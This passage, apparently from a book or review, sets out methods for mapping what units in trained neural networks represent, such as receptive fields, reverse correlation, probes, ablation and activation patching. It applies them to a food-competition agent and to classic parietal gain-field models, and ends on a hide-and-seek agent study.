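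Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, examined the evidence that neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, represent how much reward each action will bring. They simulated neurons whose firing drifted at random, unrelated to the task, and the standard analysis classified 42% of them as representing an action's value. Both the firing and the values changed slowly, so they often rose or fell together by chance. For real neurons, they then compared each neuron's correlation with the values from its own session to its correlations with values from other sessions. In one set of recordings, the share classified as representing value fell from 32% to 3.6%. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* argues that these signals exist but accepts that slow drift makes them hard to demonstrate.

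Because this agent has thousands of states and no noise in its network, even a tiny preference will be statistically significant in a permutation test. The size of the score matters more. So does a comparison with an untrained network, which shows how much selectivity the inputs and the wiring produce without learning.

### Maps of one variable and maps of several

The simplest receptive-field map shows a unit's response to one variable, averaged over all the others. For h, with the Dominant facing north, the averages for food in rows 0 to 4 are 0, 0.21, 0.63, 1.25 and 2.08. They rise because food further north has more Dominant positions to the south of it, but the map could suggest that h responds to the food's position alone.

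Holding the Dominant's position fixed shows what the unit does. When the Dominant faces north in row 1, the unit's responses to food in the five rows are 0, 0, 1, 2 and 3. When it faces north in row 3, the responses are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. The field is a half-plane whose edge moves with the Dominant.

Reverse correlation, a method from the physiology of vision, would not reveal this. The experimenter presents many random stimuli and averages them, giving each a weight equal to the response it produced. Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, applied it to artificial networks. If xᵢ is the i-th input and yᵢ is the unit's response to it, the estimated field is

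Σ yᵢxᵢ / Σ yᵢ.

In the food task, each grid contains a single 1, so the value for a food cell is the share of the unit's total response that occurs with food in that cell. All cells occur equally often, so the result is the single-variable map on another scale. For h, each cell in row 4 gets 10%, and cells in rows 3, 2, 1 and 0 get 6%, 3%, 1% and 0%. The Dominant's grid shows the same values upside down. The unit responds to the relative positions of the food and the Dominant, but the two grids together suggest that it detects food in the north and a Dominant in the south.

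*Estimating Receptive Fields from Responses to Natural Stimuli with Asymmetric Intensity Distributions* lists three conditions the method needs to work reliably for a unit that applies a fixed function to a weighted sum of its inputs. The stimuli must be uncorrelated, they must be spread evenly in all directions around their average, and the average stimulus that evokes a response must differ from the average of all stimuli. Random grey-level noise can meet the first two conditions, but grids with a single 1 do not.

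Even with noise, the average of the inputs that produce a given response may capture little of what a network does. Borji and Lin fed a million noise images to a network that recognised handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy. For each digit, they averaged the noise images that the network classified as that digit, and many of the averages looked like the digits. But when they used the averages as templates to classify real digits, the accuracy was 25.8%, compared with 10% for guessing.

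A perfect visibility unit fails the last condition because all its single-variable maps are flat. If the food is in row r, a Dominant facing north sees it from the 5r cells further south, and a Dominant facing south sees it from the 5(4 − r) cells further north. These counts always add up to 20, as do those for east and west. The Dominant therefore sees the food in 40 of the 96 combinations of its cell and heading, or 41.7%, wherever the food is. Reversing the roles gives the same percentage for every Dominant cell. For each heading, the food is in front in 250 of the 600 pairs of positions, which is also 41.7%. If cells level with the food count as visible, each heading adds four cells, and every figure becomes 56 in 96, or 58.3%.

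Single-variable maps would therefore show no pattern for a perfect visibility unit but clear patterns for h and many less useful units. A researcher who relied only on these maps would discard the visibility unit.

The same calculation gives a baseline for linear probes. Each input, taken alone, is equally common whether or not the Dominant sees the food. If a researcher trains a probe on the raw inputs over all starting states, using linear discriminant analysis, logistic regression or least squares, every input therefore gets a weight of zero. The probe always predicts the more common answer, which is right 58.3% of the time. This also holds for egocentric input, because each egocentric food cell mixes room cells that all have the same proportion of states in which the Dominant sees the food.

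This baseline depends on how the researcher fits the probe. The rule "predict seen if h is above zero" is also linear in the raw inputs, since h is positive exactly when a weighted sum of them exceeds a threshold. This rule is correct in 1,650 of the 2,400 arrangements, or 68.75%. The usual fitting methods do not find it because they minimise an average error that no linear combination of these inputs can reduce.

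Labash and colleagues fitted their probes with linear discriminant analysis and included the raw input among the layers they probed. If they had used only starting states, the probe on the raw input should have scored about 58%. A clearly higher score would mean that the probes used later moments, when the Subordinate's position already reveals its decision.

Maps of two variables show part of the pattern. When the Dominant faces north, the share of arrangements in which it sees the food rises from 0% for food in row 0 to 83% for food in row 4. When it faces south, the trend reverses, so the average over headings is flat. Statisticians call this an interaction, and *Semi-orthogonal subspaces* treats a significant interaction as the sign that a neuron combines variables rather than responding to each separately. But two-variable maps of visibility still show intermediate averages. Only a joint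 map of the food's position and the Dominant's position and heading shows that the unit is always fully on or fully off.

The researcher can produce such a map directly by fixing the Dominant's cell and heading, moving the food through the other 24 cells and recording each unit's responses. Repeating this for every cell and heading gives 100 small maps for each unit.

The researcher can condense the 100 maps of u by plotting the food's place relative to the Dominant, rather than its place in the room, and turning the plot so that the Dominant always faces up. The food can be up to four cells away in each direction, so the plot measures 9 × 9. All 100 maps then line up, with an activation of 0 in the four upper rows and 1 everywhere else. If the maps of a real unit line up in this way, the unit responds to the food's place as seen from the Dominant, wherever the two are in the room.

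The researcher should still plot the four headings separately. Unit h responds only when the Dominant faces north, but a plot averaged over the headings would show a weak response to food anywhere in front of the Dominant, so h would look like a weaker version of a complete visibility unit.

Gradients give a quicker but less complete map. The gradient shows how much a small change in each input would change the activation. When h is active, its gradient reveals how the unit works because it equals the weights, which are the row number for each food cell and minus the row number for each Dominant cell. But h is inactive in about nine tenths of the arrangements, and its gradient there is zero.

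Small changes also do not occur in this task, since food is either in a cell or not. The difference between two cells' gradients estimates the effect of moving the food from one to the other. Suppose the Dominant faces north in row 1 and the food is in row 3, so that the activation h is 2. The gradients give the correct activation of 3 if the food moves to row 4, but they give −1 instead of 0 if it moves to row 0.

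Researchers also use gradients to search for the input that activates a unit most. For h, this is food in row 4 with a north-facing Dominant in row 0, an extreme case that reveals little about the rest of the field. For u, 1,400 arrangements produce the same maximum activation. The method has also worked poorly in larger networks. When Gale and colleagues showed people images generated this way for AlexNet, most people saw a common object in the images for fewer than 5% of the units in the two hidden layers tested.

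### Mapping the memory cells

An LSTM cell has a memory, so its map can change from one time step to the next. In *Biologically plausible gated recurrent neural networks for working memory and learning-to-learn*, van den Berg, Roelfsema and Bohte (2024) mapped the units of small networks in this way. The networks had seven memory units, simpler than LSTM cells, and learned by trial and error. A coloured mark showed whether to look towards a cue or away from it. The cue then appeared briefly on the left or right, and the network had to wait before responding.

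The correct direction depends on a combination of facts, as visibility does. The network must look left if the cue is on the left and the mark is blue, or if the cue is on the right and the mark is green. A unit that represents "look left" therefore has the same average activity for both cue positions and for both colours. The researchers found memory units that were more active during the delay for one response direction than for the other.

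They also found that selectivity changed over the trial. While the cue was visible, nearly all units responded to several features. When the signal to respond came, few of the units controlling the memory gates were still selective, but most memory units still distinguished the colour, the cue's position and their combination. Averaging over the whole trial would have mixed these stages.

In the food-competition agent, the first time step is the best place to start, because the memory is empty and the Subordinate has not yet moved. After that, the Subordinate's path depends on its decision, which can confound comparisons between starting states. A researcher could avoid this by forcing it through the same moves from every starting state, including a turn that puts both the Dominant and the food out of view. If a cell's activation after that turn still depends on whether the Dominant saw the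 food, the cell stores relevant information.

A joint map can show what a memory cell stores. A cell that stores the answer has flat single-variable maps, but its joint map divides at the Dominant's position. A cell that stores only the food's position has a clear map for the food and no response to the Dominant. The researcher should map the cell's stored value as well as its activation, because the output gate can hold back a value until the network uses it.

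Reverse correlation can account for timing by averaging the inputs that came a fixed interval before the response. *Predictive Feedback Can Account for Biphasic Responses in the Lateral Geniculate Nucleus* uses this method to map units in a model of a visual relay in the brain, with 50,000 noise images and intervals of 30 to 90 milliseconds. For the food-competition agent, the method would show when each input matters, but a cell that stored visibility would still have a flat map at every interval.

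### Separating visibility from reward and movement

Even a perfect joint map would not prove that a unit represents visibility, because the task ties visibility to reward. A unit that estimates expected reward will have almost the same map, since the penalty for each step is too small to separate the two.

Neuroscientists face a similar problem with attention. Experimenters usually direct an animal's attention to a place by rewarding it for responses there. *The role of prefrontal catecholamines in attention and working memory* points out that many such tasks cannot distinguish a neuron that signals attention from one that signals reward. *Single trial neuronal activity dynamics of attentional intensity* (Ghosh and Maunsell, 2021) avoided this problem by separating how intensely monkeys attended from the reward they expected and the movements they made. Neurons in visual area V4 carried a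 clear signal of attention but only a weak one of immediate reward or choice.

A researcher could use the agent's mistakes to separate visibility from movement, by comparing seen and unseen food in episodes where the agent did the same thing. *Dynamics of mesoscale brain network during visual discrimination learning* describes mice that had to lick for one pattern and hold back for another. To measure how neurons responded to the patterns, the researchers balanced the numbers of correct and incorrect choices. The fully egocentric agent fails to take the food in about 730 of its 11,000 safe starting states, and takes it in about 110 of the 15,400 unsafe ones.

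The agent's mistakes are hard to interpret, though. If a visibility unit wrongly signals "unseen" and the agent therefore eats forbidden food, the unit's activation will match the agent's action rather than whether the food was actually seen, just as a movement unit's would.

It is also risky to rule out a variable because its correlation with the unit is not significant. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated neurons that represented only the probability of choosing an action. The standard test classified 38% of them as representing the value of exactly one action, because their correlation with the other action's value happened not to be significant. A researcher would make the same mistake by calling a unit a visibility unit because it correlated significantly with visibility but not with movement.

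Changing the situation is a stronger test. The table shows how four kinds of unit should respond to changes that have different effects on visibility, reward and movement.

| Change | Food is visible | Any object is in front of the Dominant | Expected reward | Planned movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food the Dominant sees becomes safe to eat | Same | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Unseen food moves from ahead of the Subordinate to its left | Same | Same | Nearly the same | Changes |
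| A wall hides food in front of the Dominant | Changes | Same | Changes | Changes |
| The Dominant faces the food but cannot see | Changes | Same | Changes | Changes |
| An inedible decoy moves in front of the Dominant while the food stays behind it | Same | Changes | Same | Same |

Only the second change is possible without further training. Changing the reward in the simulator does not affect a trained network unless its input also shows the change, for example with a marker for food that is always safe. Walls and decoys also need their own input grids.

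Filling in the unused obstacle grid of the 2019 network would not be a fair test, because the network never learned to use that grid. Training adjusts a weight in proportion to its input, so weights attached to an always-empty grid stay close to their random starting values, and the network's response to a wall would be mostly noise. A researcher would have to train a new agent in rooms with walls, and that agent might solve the task differently from the original.

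The simplest way to represent a Dominant that cannot see is to set all four direction inputs to zero. In the worked example, this silences all four units like h, so u is 1, which means "unseen". That answer is correct, but the network gives it only because no direction is present, since it has no input for blindness. A better test would keep the direction and add an input that marks the Dominant as blind. A new agent would learn what this input means in some arrangements, and the researcher would test it in others. The Dominant could then face food without seeing it, which breaks the usual link between the two. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* describes such links as what an animal could rely on if it only read behaviour, for example by expecting others to approach whatever they face with open eyes.

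### Silencing units and swapping their values

Ablation is the simplest way to test whether the agent uses a unit. The researcher fixes the unit's activation at zero or at its average and runs the agent again. In the worked example, silencing h should make the network treat food in front of a north-facing Dominant as unseen, so the agent would wrongly go for it in those 250 arrangements and behave normally in the other 2,150. The overall score would fall by only about ten percentage points. The pattern of errors is much better evidence of what h does than the size of the drop, because damage to almost any useful unit could lower the score.

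Silencing u by setting it to zero gives the rest of the network the same signal as when the Dominant sees the food, so the agent should stop eating altogether. Setting u to its average of 0.58 instead gives it a value that never occurs in normal operation. Morcos and colleagues found that the choice matters in image classifiers, where fixing units at their average did more damage than fixing them at zero.

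An agent may also stop eating because it can no longer move towards food. Setting u to 1 helps distinguish these cases. If u represents visibility, the agent should now walk to food wherever it is, including food the Dominant sees. If u drives forward movement, the agent should go forward regardless of where the food is.

A researcher also needs to know how much damage to expect from silencing any unit. The natural comparison is with random units from the same layer that have a similar average and range of activation, since silencing a unit that is nearly always off does little. For four candidates in a layer of 32 units, there are 35,960 possible groups of four to draw from. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* also compares single units with random mixtures of the layer's activations. In the image classifiers tested, removing single units harmed particular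 classes more than removing random mixtures did, though the difference in overall accuracy was small.

Silencing a highly selective unit may do little damage to a network's performance. In a network that classified small photographs, Morcos and colleagues found that silencing more selective units tended to do less damage (a correlation of −0.43). One possible reason is that other units duplicate what the silenced unit does. Leavitt and Morcos warn in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) that such duplication can make single-unit ablations misleading.

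*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* also distinguishes between what a trained network relies on and what it needed to learn. Ablation can test only the first. The second was tested by training image classifiers with a penalty on selective units. According to the paper, networks do not need to learn selectivity to individual classes, and this selectivity sometimes made them worse. An agent might likewise rely on its visibility unit even though other agents could learn the task equally well without one.

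Activation patching is a more precise test because the replacement value comes from a real situation. It overwrites activations in one run with activations saved from a run on a different input (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). In a language-model example from *PatchLens* (2026), a prompt about the Eiffel Tower leads to the answer "Paris", and a prompt about the Colosseum leads to "Rome". The experimenter runs the second prompt but inserts an activation from the first. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts.

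For the food-competition agent, the two situations should differ only in the Dominant's heading. For example, the food could be north of the Dominant, which faces north in the first situation and south in the second. The researcher runs the first situation, where the Dominant sees the food, but sets the unit to its value from the second. If the agent uses the unit as a visibility signal, it should go for the food. The reverse swap should make it avoid food that is safe. There are 2,200 such pairs, or 24,200 if each is repeated for all eleven starting rows, so the researcher need not rely on a single example.

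Other pairs of runs can rule out alternatives, such as the value encoding a movement plan rather than visibility. For this test, the value should come from an "unseen" run in which the food is somewhere else. The agent will go to the food in the current room if the value encodes visibility, but towards where the food was in the other run if it encodes a movement plan.

Two runs in which the Dominant sees the food can separate visibility from heading. In one, the food is north of a Dominant that faces north, and in the other, it is south of a Dominant that faces south. Swapping a visibility unit's value between the runs should change nothing, since the value is the same in both. Swapping the value of a unit that represents heading should make the network treat the food as unseen, because the network would then combine food in the north with a Dominant that faces south.

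The right measure of a swap's effect is the action itself, or the differences between the actions' scores. Swapping a unit that affects only V, the estimate shared by all five actions, could change every score by hundreds of points without changing the choice. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the measure and the method of replacement can both change the conclusions. Some methods also appear to push the network into states unlike any it normally enters, which is a reason to take replacement values from real situations rather than add noise.

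While the Subordinate can see both the Dominant and the food, the network can recalculate visibility at every step. Swapping a unit's value for only one step may therefore not change where the agent ends up, even if the unit is essential. The researcher should keep the swapped value in place for the whole episode, or wait until the Dominant is out of view and then change the values stored in the LSTM cells.

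If swapping a single unit leaves the output unchanged, that unit may still carry the relevant information, because a duplicate may have preserved the original answer or the information may be spread over several units. *PatchLens* interprets an unchanged output as a sign that the information lies elsewhere, which is too simple for a single unit. Swapping larger and larger groups of units can settle the question. In the worked example, swapping only h changes the choice in the quarter of pairs where the Dominant faces north in the "seen" run. Swapping all four units changes it in every pair, even though none of them represents visibility on its own.

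## Early networks whose hidden units were mapped

Trained networks can also contain units that together compute a spatial relationship that no single unit represents. Such units appeared in one of the first networks to be mapped the way physiologists map neurons, which David Zipser and Richard Andersen trained in 1988 to work out where an object lies relative to the head. They compared its hidden units, those between the input and the output, with neurons that Andersen's group had recorded in monkeys. The task involved no other agent, but the network had to combine two positions, as the food-competition agent must.

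### Gain fields in the parietal cortex

Because the eyes move, locating an object relative to the head requires knowing both where its image falls on the retina and where the eyes are pointing. For small angles, the object's position is the sum of the two. If the image is 10° to the right of the centre of gaze and the eyes point 20° to the left, the object is 10° to the left of straight ahead.

People and monkeys with damage to the posterior parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, can see objects but cannot reach for them accurately. *The role of the posterior parietal cortex in coordinate transformations* (Andersen and Zipser, 1988) describes recordings from area 7a, part of this region. The experimenters held the monkey's head still and mapped a neuron's receptive field while the animal looked straight ahead. They then had it look at nine points and each time flashed a light at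 the same place on the retina. One neuron responded strongly when the monkey looked up and to the left, less when it looked straight ahead, and not at all when it looked down and to the right. This pattern of responses across eye positions is the neuron's gain field.

The receptive field itself stayed at the same place on the retina, and only the strength of the response changed. Andersen and Zipser therefore described the firing rate as a product,

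A = G(eₓ, e_y) × W(rₓ, r_y),

where W is the response to a place on the retina and G is a factor set by the eye position. One worry was that the background also shifts on the retina when the eyes move. The experimenters made many of the recordings in darkness, and in others they used prisms to change the monkey's gaze without moving the background image. The effect persisted in 11 of the 12 neurons they tested with prisms.

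A neuron of this kind gives an ambiguous signal, because a moderate response could come from a light at the centre of its field when the gain is low or from a light near the edge when the gain is high. Andersen and Zipser found no neuron in area 7a that responded to one place relative to the head for every eye position. They concluded that information about position relative to the head must be spread over many neurons, and they used the network to show how it could be extracted.

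### The trained network

The network had 104 input units. A hundred of them formed a 10 × 10 grid representing the retina, and each responded most to a light at its own point, with neighbouring points 8° apart. The other four represented the horizontal and vertical position of the eyes. The output units represented the light's position relative to the head, and in one version their activations rose or fell steadily with that position. In the simulation that Andersen and Zipser show in most detail, nine hidden units connected the input units to the output units.

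They trained the network by backpropagation, the standard method for supervised learning. It compares the output with the correct answer, works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and changes the weights to reduce that error. After about 1,000 trials, the typical error was smaller than the 8° spacing between neighbouring retinal units.

The researchers mapped the hidden units as they had mapped the neurons, by moving a test stimulus around a field 80° across at each of nine eye positions. Much like the neurons, the units had large receptive fields that stayed in place on the retina, while their responses grew or shrank with eye position.

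Zipser (1989) reports in *The Back Propagation Technique For Modeling Cortical Computation* that the total response of every hidden unit had a planar gain field, compared with about 80% of the neurons. A gain field is "planar" if the response rises steadily as gaze shifts in one direction, like a tilted plane.

The network's wiring largely guarantees this result. While the stimulus stays at one place on the retina, only the eye-position inputs can change the weighted sum entering a hidden unit. If those inputs are linear, the sum plotted against eye position is a tilted plane. The unit's output never falls when the sum rises, so the total response must increase as gaze moves in one direction, even if the weights are random. For the same reason, such a network could not reproduce the roughly one in five neurons whose total response peaked at a particular eye position.

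The part of the response caused by the light, with background activity subtracted, is more informative because the wiring does not fix its shape. For this part, 78% of the hidden units had planar or steadily changing gain fields when the output units' activations rose or fell steadily with position, compared with 36% when each output unit responded most to one place. The figure for the neurons was 55%. Andersen and Zipser suggest that the parietal cortex may serve both kinds of output. That would fit the data, but it is only modest support for the model because a mixture of the two networks could match any figure between 36% and 78%. The result does show that the output a network must produce can change the tuning of its hidden units.

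Some neurons had receptive fields with several separate peaks. Zipser displays similar fields from the model, but three of the most complex came from untrained units. Training tended to smooth the fields and leave a single main peak. A resemblance between a neuron and a trained unit is therefore evidence about learning only if untrained units don't share it. In *Modeling cortical computation backpropagation*, Zipser recalls that the resemblance was unexpected and that the model accounted for about half the neurons in the area.

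### How addition can look like multiplication

The hidden units add their inputs, although their responses look like products. The explanation lies in the output function, an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

φ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Suppose a light adds 2 to a unit's weighted sum, and the eye position determines what the sum was beforehand. The light raises the activation by only 0.04 if the sum was −5, by 0.22 if it was −3, and by 0.46 if it was −1, because the sigmoid gets steeper over this range. At its low end, the sigmoid is almost exponential, so adding two inputs multiplies their effects (eˣ⁺ʸ = eˣ × eʸ). The curve flattens near the top, so the light raises the activation by only 0.22 if the sum was already 1.

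Units with gain fields can produce a sum of two positions. In this example, the retinal position r and the eye position e are each −1, 0 or 1, and two units respond at each retinal position. When the light is at that position, one unit's activation is 1 + e and the other's is 1 − e. Otherwise both activations are 0. The table shows the weights that produce two different outputs from these six units.

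| Retinal position at which the unit responds | Activation there | Weight for position relative to the head | Weight for retinal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 + e | 0 | −½ |
| −1 | 1 − e | −1 | −½ |
| 0 | 1 + e | ½ | 0 |
| 0 | 1 − e | −½ | 0 |
| 1 | 1 + e | 1 | ½ |
| 1 | 1 − e | 0 | ½ |

If the light is at 1 on the retina and the eyes are at −1, the two active units have activations of 0 and 2. The weights for position relative to the head give 1 × 0 + 0 × 2 = 0, which is correct because the object is straight ahead of the face. The weights for retinal position give ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1, which is also correct. A weighted sum of the six units' activations gives the position relative to the head exactly, although no single unit represents it.

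A later unit might compute that sum and represent the result by itself. According to *Distributions of Visual Receptive Fields from Retinotopic to Craniotopic Coordinates*, Zipser and Andersen argued that the brain need not contain such units, because neurons with gain fields could drive movements directly. *A Model of Self-Organizing Head-Centered Visual Responses in Primate Parietal Areas* reports that later recordings found neurons in several parietal areas that responded to places relative to the head. Likewise, if we find no visibility unit in one layer of an agent, a later layer might still contain one.

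### From eye position to a rival's position

The food's position relative to the Dominant is the difference f − d, which is a sum with one sign reversed. Units that respond to the food's position, with a gain set by the Dominant's position, could therefore compute it in the same way. *Neural dynamic foundations of a theory of higher cognition* describes an arrangement of this kind for locating a target relative to a reference object, using a joint map with the target's position along one axis and the reference object's along the other. All combinations with the same difference lie on one diagonal, so adding up the activity along each diagonal gives the target's relative position.

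Visibility also depends on the direction in which the Dominant faces, which adds a rotation. Suppose that the food is two columns east and one row north of the Dominant. If the Dominant faces east, the food is two cells ahead and one to the left. If it faces north, the food is one cell ahead and two to the right. The number of cells by which the food is ahead is

ahead = (x_food − x_dom)(east − west) + (y_food − y_dom)(north − south),

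where "east" is 1 when the Dominant faces east and 0 otherwise, and likewise for the other directions. Each term multiplies a difference in position by a heading, so the heading acts as another gain.

Unit h in the worked example of the food-competition task has a simple gain field, with zero gain unless the Dominant faces north. The unit produces this gain field by adding its inputs and setting negative sums to zero, much as the parietal model's units produce theirs with a sigmoid. Mapping the agent's first fully connected layer might therefore reveal units with gain fields for the Dominant's heading.

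### Training the same kind of network by reward

Backpropagation gives every output unit its own error and passes detailed corrections back through the network, which few neuroscientists think the brain can do. In *A R-P learning applied to a network model of cortical area 7a* (1990), Pietro Mazzoni, Andersen and Michael Jordan therefore asked whether the resemblance to neurons depended on backpropagation. They trained a similar network by broadcasting a single number, the payoff, to all its connections. The payoff was 1 when the output was correct and 0 when it was more than 80° off.

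This network had 64 retinal inputs and 32 eye-position inputs. Its hidden and output units were random, in that each either fired or stayed silent, with a probability p given by the sigmoid of its weighted sum. After each trial, every weight changed by

Δw = ρ[r(x − p) + λ(1 − r)(1 − x − p)]s,

where r is the payoff, s is the activation arriving through the connection, and x is 1 if the unit fired and 0 if it did not. The constants ρ and λ were typically 0.3 and 0.01. The first term makes the unit more likely to repeat what it has just done, especially after a high payoff. The second, much weaker term makes it more likely to do the opposite, especially after a low payoff.

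Suppose that a unit fires with a probability of 0.4, that s is 1, and that the payoff averages 0.9 when the unit fires and 0.7 when it does not. On average, the first term then raises the weight by 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.162 when the unit fires and lowers it by 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.084 when it does not. The average change over both cases is 0.4 × 0.162 − 0.6 × 0.084 = +0.014, so the unit gradually fires more often for this input. If firing made no difference to the payoff, the average change would be zero. Learning requires no information about which output was wrong, because the unit's random variation shows whether firing raises the payoff.

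The network learned the task in about as many trials as a similar network trained by backpropagation, though its error fluctuated much more. Both performed extremely well on new combinations of retinal and eye position that led to places that had occurred in training. For other places, both made some errors but did considerably better than untrained networks. In about 200 simulations, fewer than 1% of the reward-trained networks got stuck in a poor solution, compared with about 5% of those trained by backpropagation.

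In *A more biologically plausible learning rule for neural networks* (1991), Mazzoni, Andersen and Jordan mapped the hidden units by measuring each unit's probability of firing. The units again had large receptive fields and largely planar gain fields for their total response. The researchers judged by eye, without computing a score, that the units resembled the neurons about as closely as those in the earlier model had. They concluded that a network does not need backpropagation to acquire "biologically interesting properties".

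Mazzoni and colleagues also exchanged the weights of the two networks. For a given set of training examples, the weights that one network had learned worked in the other with no appreciable loss of accuracy. They took this to mean that the two solutions were equivalent, although the individual weights differed. The exchange is weaker evidence than it seems, because a unit in the backpropagation network outputs the same sigmoid value that serves as a firing probability in the other network, so a good set of weights should work in either. The result therefore does not show that the two methods divided the computation among the hidden units in the same way.

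The planar gain fields also provide little evidence about learning, because these eye-position inputs were linear too, and almost any weights would make the total response rise in one direction of gaze. The experiment shows that a network can learn this transformation from a single reward signal, and that its units then roughly resemble those that backpropagation produces.

Other work also suggests that gain fields do not depend on one particular learning rule. In *A Modeling Study of the Emergence of Eye Position Gain Fields*, both steadily changing and peaked gain fields emerged in a self-organising network. Gain fields can arise whenever units combine position signals through a suitable non-linear function.

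The result applies only partly to the food-competition agent. Mazzoni and colleagues calculated the reward from the correct answer and gave it immediately, graded by the size of the error, so they described the procedure as supervised learning. The food-competition agent receives its large reward or penalty only when it eats, after a series of moves, and the reward does not show whether a mistake was in judging visibility or in navigating. Its training still uses backpropagation to spread the error in its reward estimates over the weights. The sparser reward, rather than the method of adjusting the weights, might give the agent different units.

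### What a unit does to later units

A map of what drives a unit doesn't show how the unit affects the rest of the network. Sidney Lehky and Terrence Sejnowski demonstrated this problem with a network that estimated the curvature of simple geometrical surfaces from the shading in images of them. Shading indicates curvature because a curved surface usually gets gradually lighter or darker across its width.

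Lehky and Sejnowski (1988), in *Network model of shape-from-shading*, report that the network's units developed receptive fields surprisingly similar to those of neurons in the visual cortex. Physiologists commonly regard those neurons as detectors of bars or edges, like the cells that Hubel and Wiesel mapped with slits of light. Nobody had associated such receptive fields with shading, but in this network the units helped to compute curvature. A researcher who knew only their receptive fields could easily have mistaken the units for edge detectors.

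Lehky and Sejnowski therefore argued that researchers should also consider a neuron's connections to later neurons, which they called its projective field. Their network shows that the same kind of receptive field is compatible with at least two functions, which differ in how later units use the signal. It does not show that the neurons in the visual cortex compute curvature.

In another example, from Zipser's 1989 report, a network with two hidden units learned to copy a round spot from a 10 × 10 input grid to an identical output grid. The two units came to represent the spot's position along two perpendicular axes. When Zipser tested them with a dark bar at different angles, both were strongly tuned to its orientation, although the network had never received a bar during training. The tuning was a side effect of representing position. When Zipser retrained the network from different random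 weights, the two axes pointed in different directions, so the units' preferred orientations presumably changed too.

The six units in the table show how much a unit's receptive field and projective field can differ. The unit that responds at −1 with an activation of 1 + e has a clear receptive field and a perfectly planar gain field. Its weight to the output for position relative to the head is zero, so silencing it would leave that output unchanged. The same unit, with the same receptive field, is necessary for the retinal output, where its weight is −½.

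The projective field of a unit directly before the output is its outgoing weights. For a unit deeper in the network, researchers have to measure the field by changing the unit's activation and recording the effect on later units and on the choice of action. In the food-competition agent, the units of the second fully connected layer feed an LSTM, and some of their connections affect the memory cells' gates, so the effect of the same change can vary with what the memory already contains. A unit that marks food as unseen might have a strong influence when the network stores that fact and almost none later, so researchers would need to measure the effect at several points in an episode.

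### Units as general-purpose building blocks

The parietal model's hidden units have a clear role because the network has a single task. Alexandre Pouget and Sejnowski proposed in *Spatial Transformations in the Parietal Cortex Using Basis Functions* (1997) that neurons with gain fields may have no such fixed role. They treat these neurons as basis functions, a set of simple functions, such as sines and cosines, whose weighted sums can approximate a very wide range of other functions.

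Pouget and Sejnowski simulated 121 units. Each unit multiplied one of 11 bell-shaped responses to retinal position by one of 11 sigmoid responses to eye position. They left these units untrained and adjusted only the weights from them to two outputs, using 441 combinations of retinal and eye position. One output had to respond most to a certain place relative to the head, and the other to a certain place on the retina. Both outputs used the same 121 units, and both came within 3% of the correct values on average.

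The multiplication is essential for an output that responds to only one place relative to the head, because adding a function of r to a function of e cannot produce such an output. Suppose f(r) + g(e) is 1 when r + e = 0 and 0 otherwise. Then the outputs for (r, e) = (1, −1) and (−1, 1) add up to 2, while those for (1, 1) and (−1, −1) add up to 0. But both sums equal f(1) + f(−1) + g(1) + g(−1), so no such f and g exist.

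Multiplication by a linear gain is not enough either. With the light at r = 0, the output has to be 0, 1 and 0 at eye positions e = −1, 0 and 1, and no weighted sum of 1 + e and 1 − e can rise and then fall. Adding a unit with the gain max(0, e), which stays at zero for half the range, solves the problem, because (1 + e) − 2 max(0, e) gives exactly 0, 1 and 0. Pouget and Sejnowski therefore looked for signs that neurons' gain fields flatten out. They extrapolated from measurements of 174 neurons and estimated that many would stop firing within the eyes' normal range of 40° from straight ahead. They also showed that a sigmoid sampled at nine eye positions can look like a plane, so a coarse map may not show the curvature that makes a unit useful.

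The original model did not need such units when its output rose steadily with position, because the whole transformation is then linear. Zipser recalls that he had given the network a hidden layer that the task did not require. In that case, the hidden units' gain fields performed a calculation that the network could have done more simply. Finding a particular kind of tuning in a trained network therefore does not show that the task required it.

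If the building-block account is right, a unit may not use any single coordinate system. In Pouget and Sejnowski's *Spatial Representations in the Parietal Cortex May Use Basis Functions*, an earlier and shorter version of the argument, the units represent position in several frames of reference at once. People with hemineglect, which can follow damage to the parietal cortex, tend to ignore one side of space. The account predicts that damage to shared units should affect what is on that side of the retina as well as what is on that side of the body or the surroundings. Pouget and Sejnowski cite studies of patients whose neglect mixes these frames of reference.

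The number of general-purpose units needed grows quickly with the number of variables, however. With 11 settings for each variable, two variables need 121 units, three need 1,331 and four need 14,641. Pouget and Sejnowski accept that a network trained by backpropagation for one task can manage with far fewer, because it develops only the units that task requires. In the food-competition task, a separate unit for every combination of food position, Dominant position and heading would require 2,400 units, but the agent's fully connected layers have only 32 each. The agent is therefore more likely to have specialised units, though some could serve two purposes, since it needs the food's position both to judge visibility and to find its way.

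Ablation could help tell these possibilities apart. Silencing a specialised unit like h should impair only the agent's judgement of visibility, while silencing a shared unit should also make the agent take poor routes to food that it correctly treats as safe.

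## Agents that carry information about being seen and about others' goals

A unit can represent what a rival sees only if the network contains that information. Two studies of reward-trained agents looked for such social information by fitting linear probes to whole layers. One probed a hider's network for whether the pursuer could see the hider, and the other probed a cooperating agent's network for its partners' destinations.

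### A hider and its pursuer

In *Visual Hide and Seek*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2019) put two agents in a simulated three-dimensional arena with obstacles to hide behind. The hider is the learning agent and receives only a first-person image with a 120-degree field of view. It can move forward or backward, turn left or right, or stand still. The seeker follows a fixed program. It heads for the hider when the hider is in view, otherwise goes to where it last saw the hider, and then patrols a series of waypoints. The hider gains 0.001 points for every step it survives and loses 1 point when the seeker catches it. The hider's network has convolutional and fully connected layers and no memory.

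The researchers trained hiders from scratch in seven versions of the game. In the basic version, the hider moved at 2 units per second and the seeker at 1.5. Other versions changed the hider's speed, made the seeker patrol at random, or also randomised the obstacles. Two versions added a visibility reward, which gave the hider 0.001 points for each step out of the seeker's sight and deducted 0.001 for each step in it.

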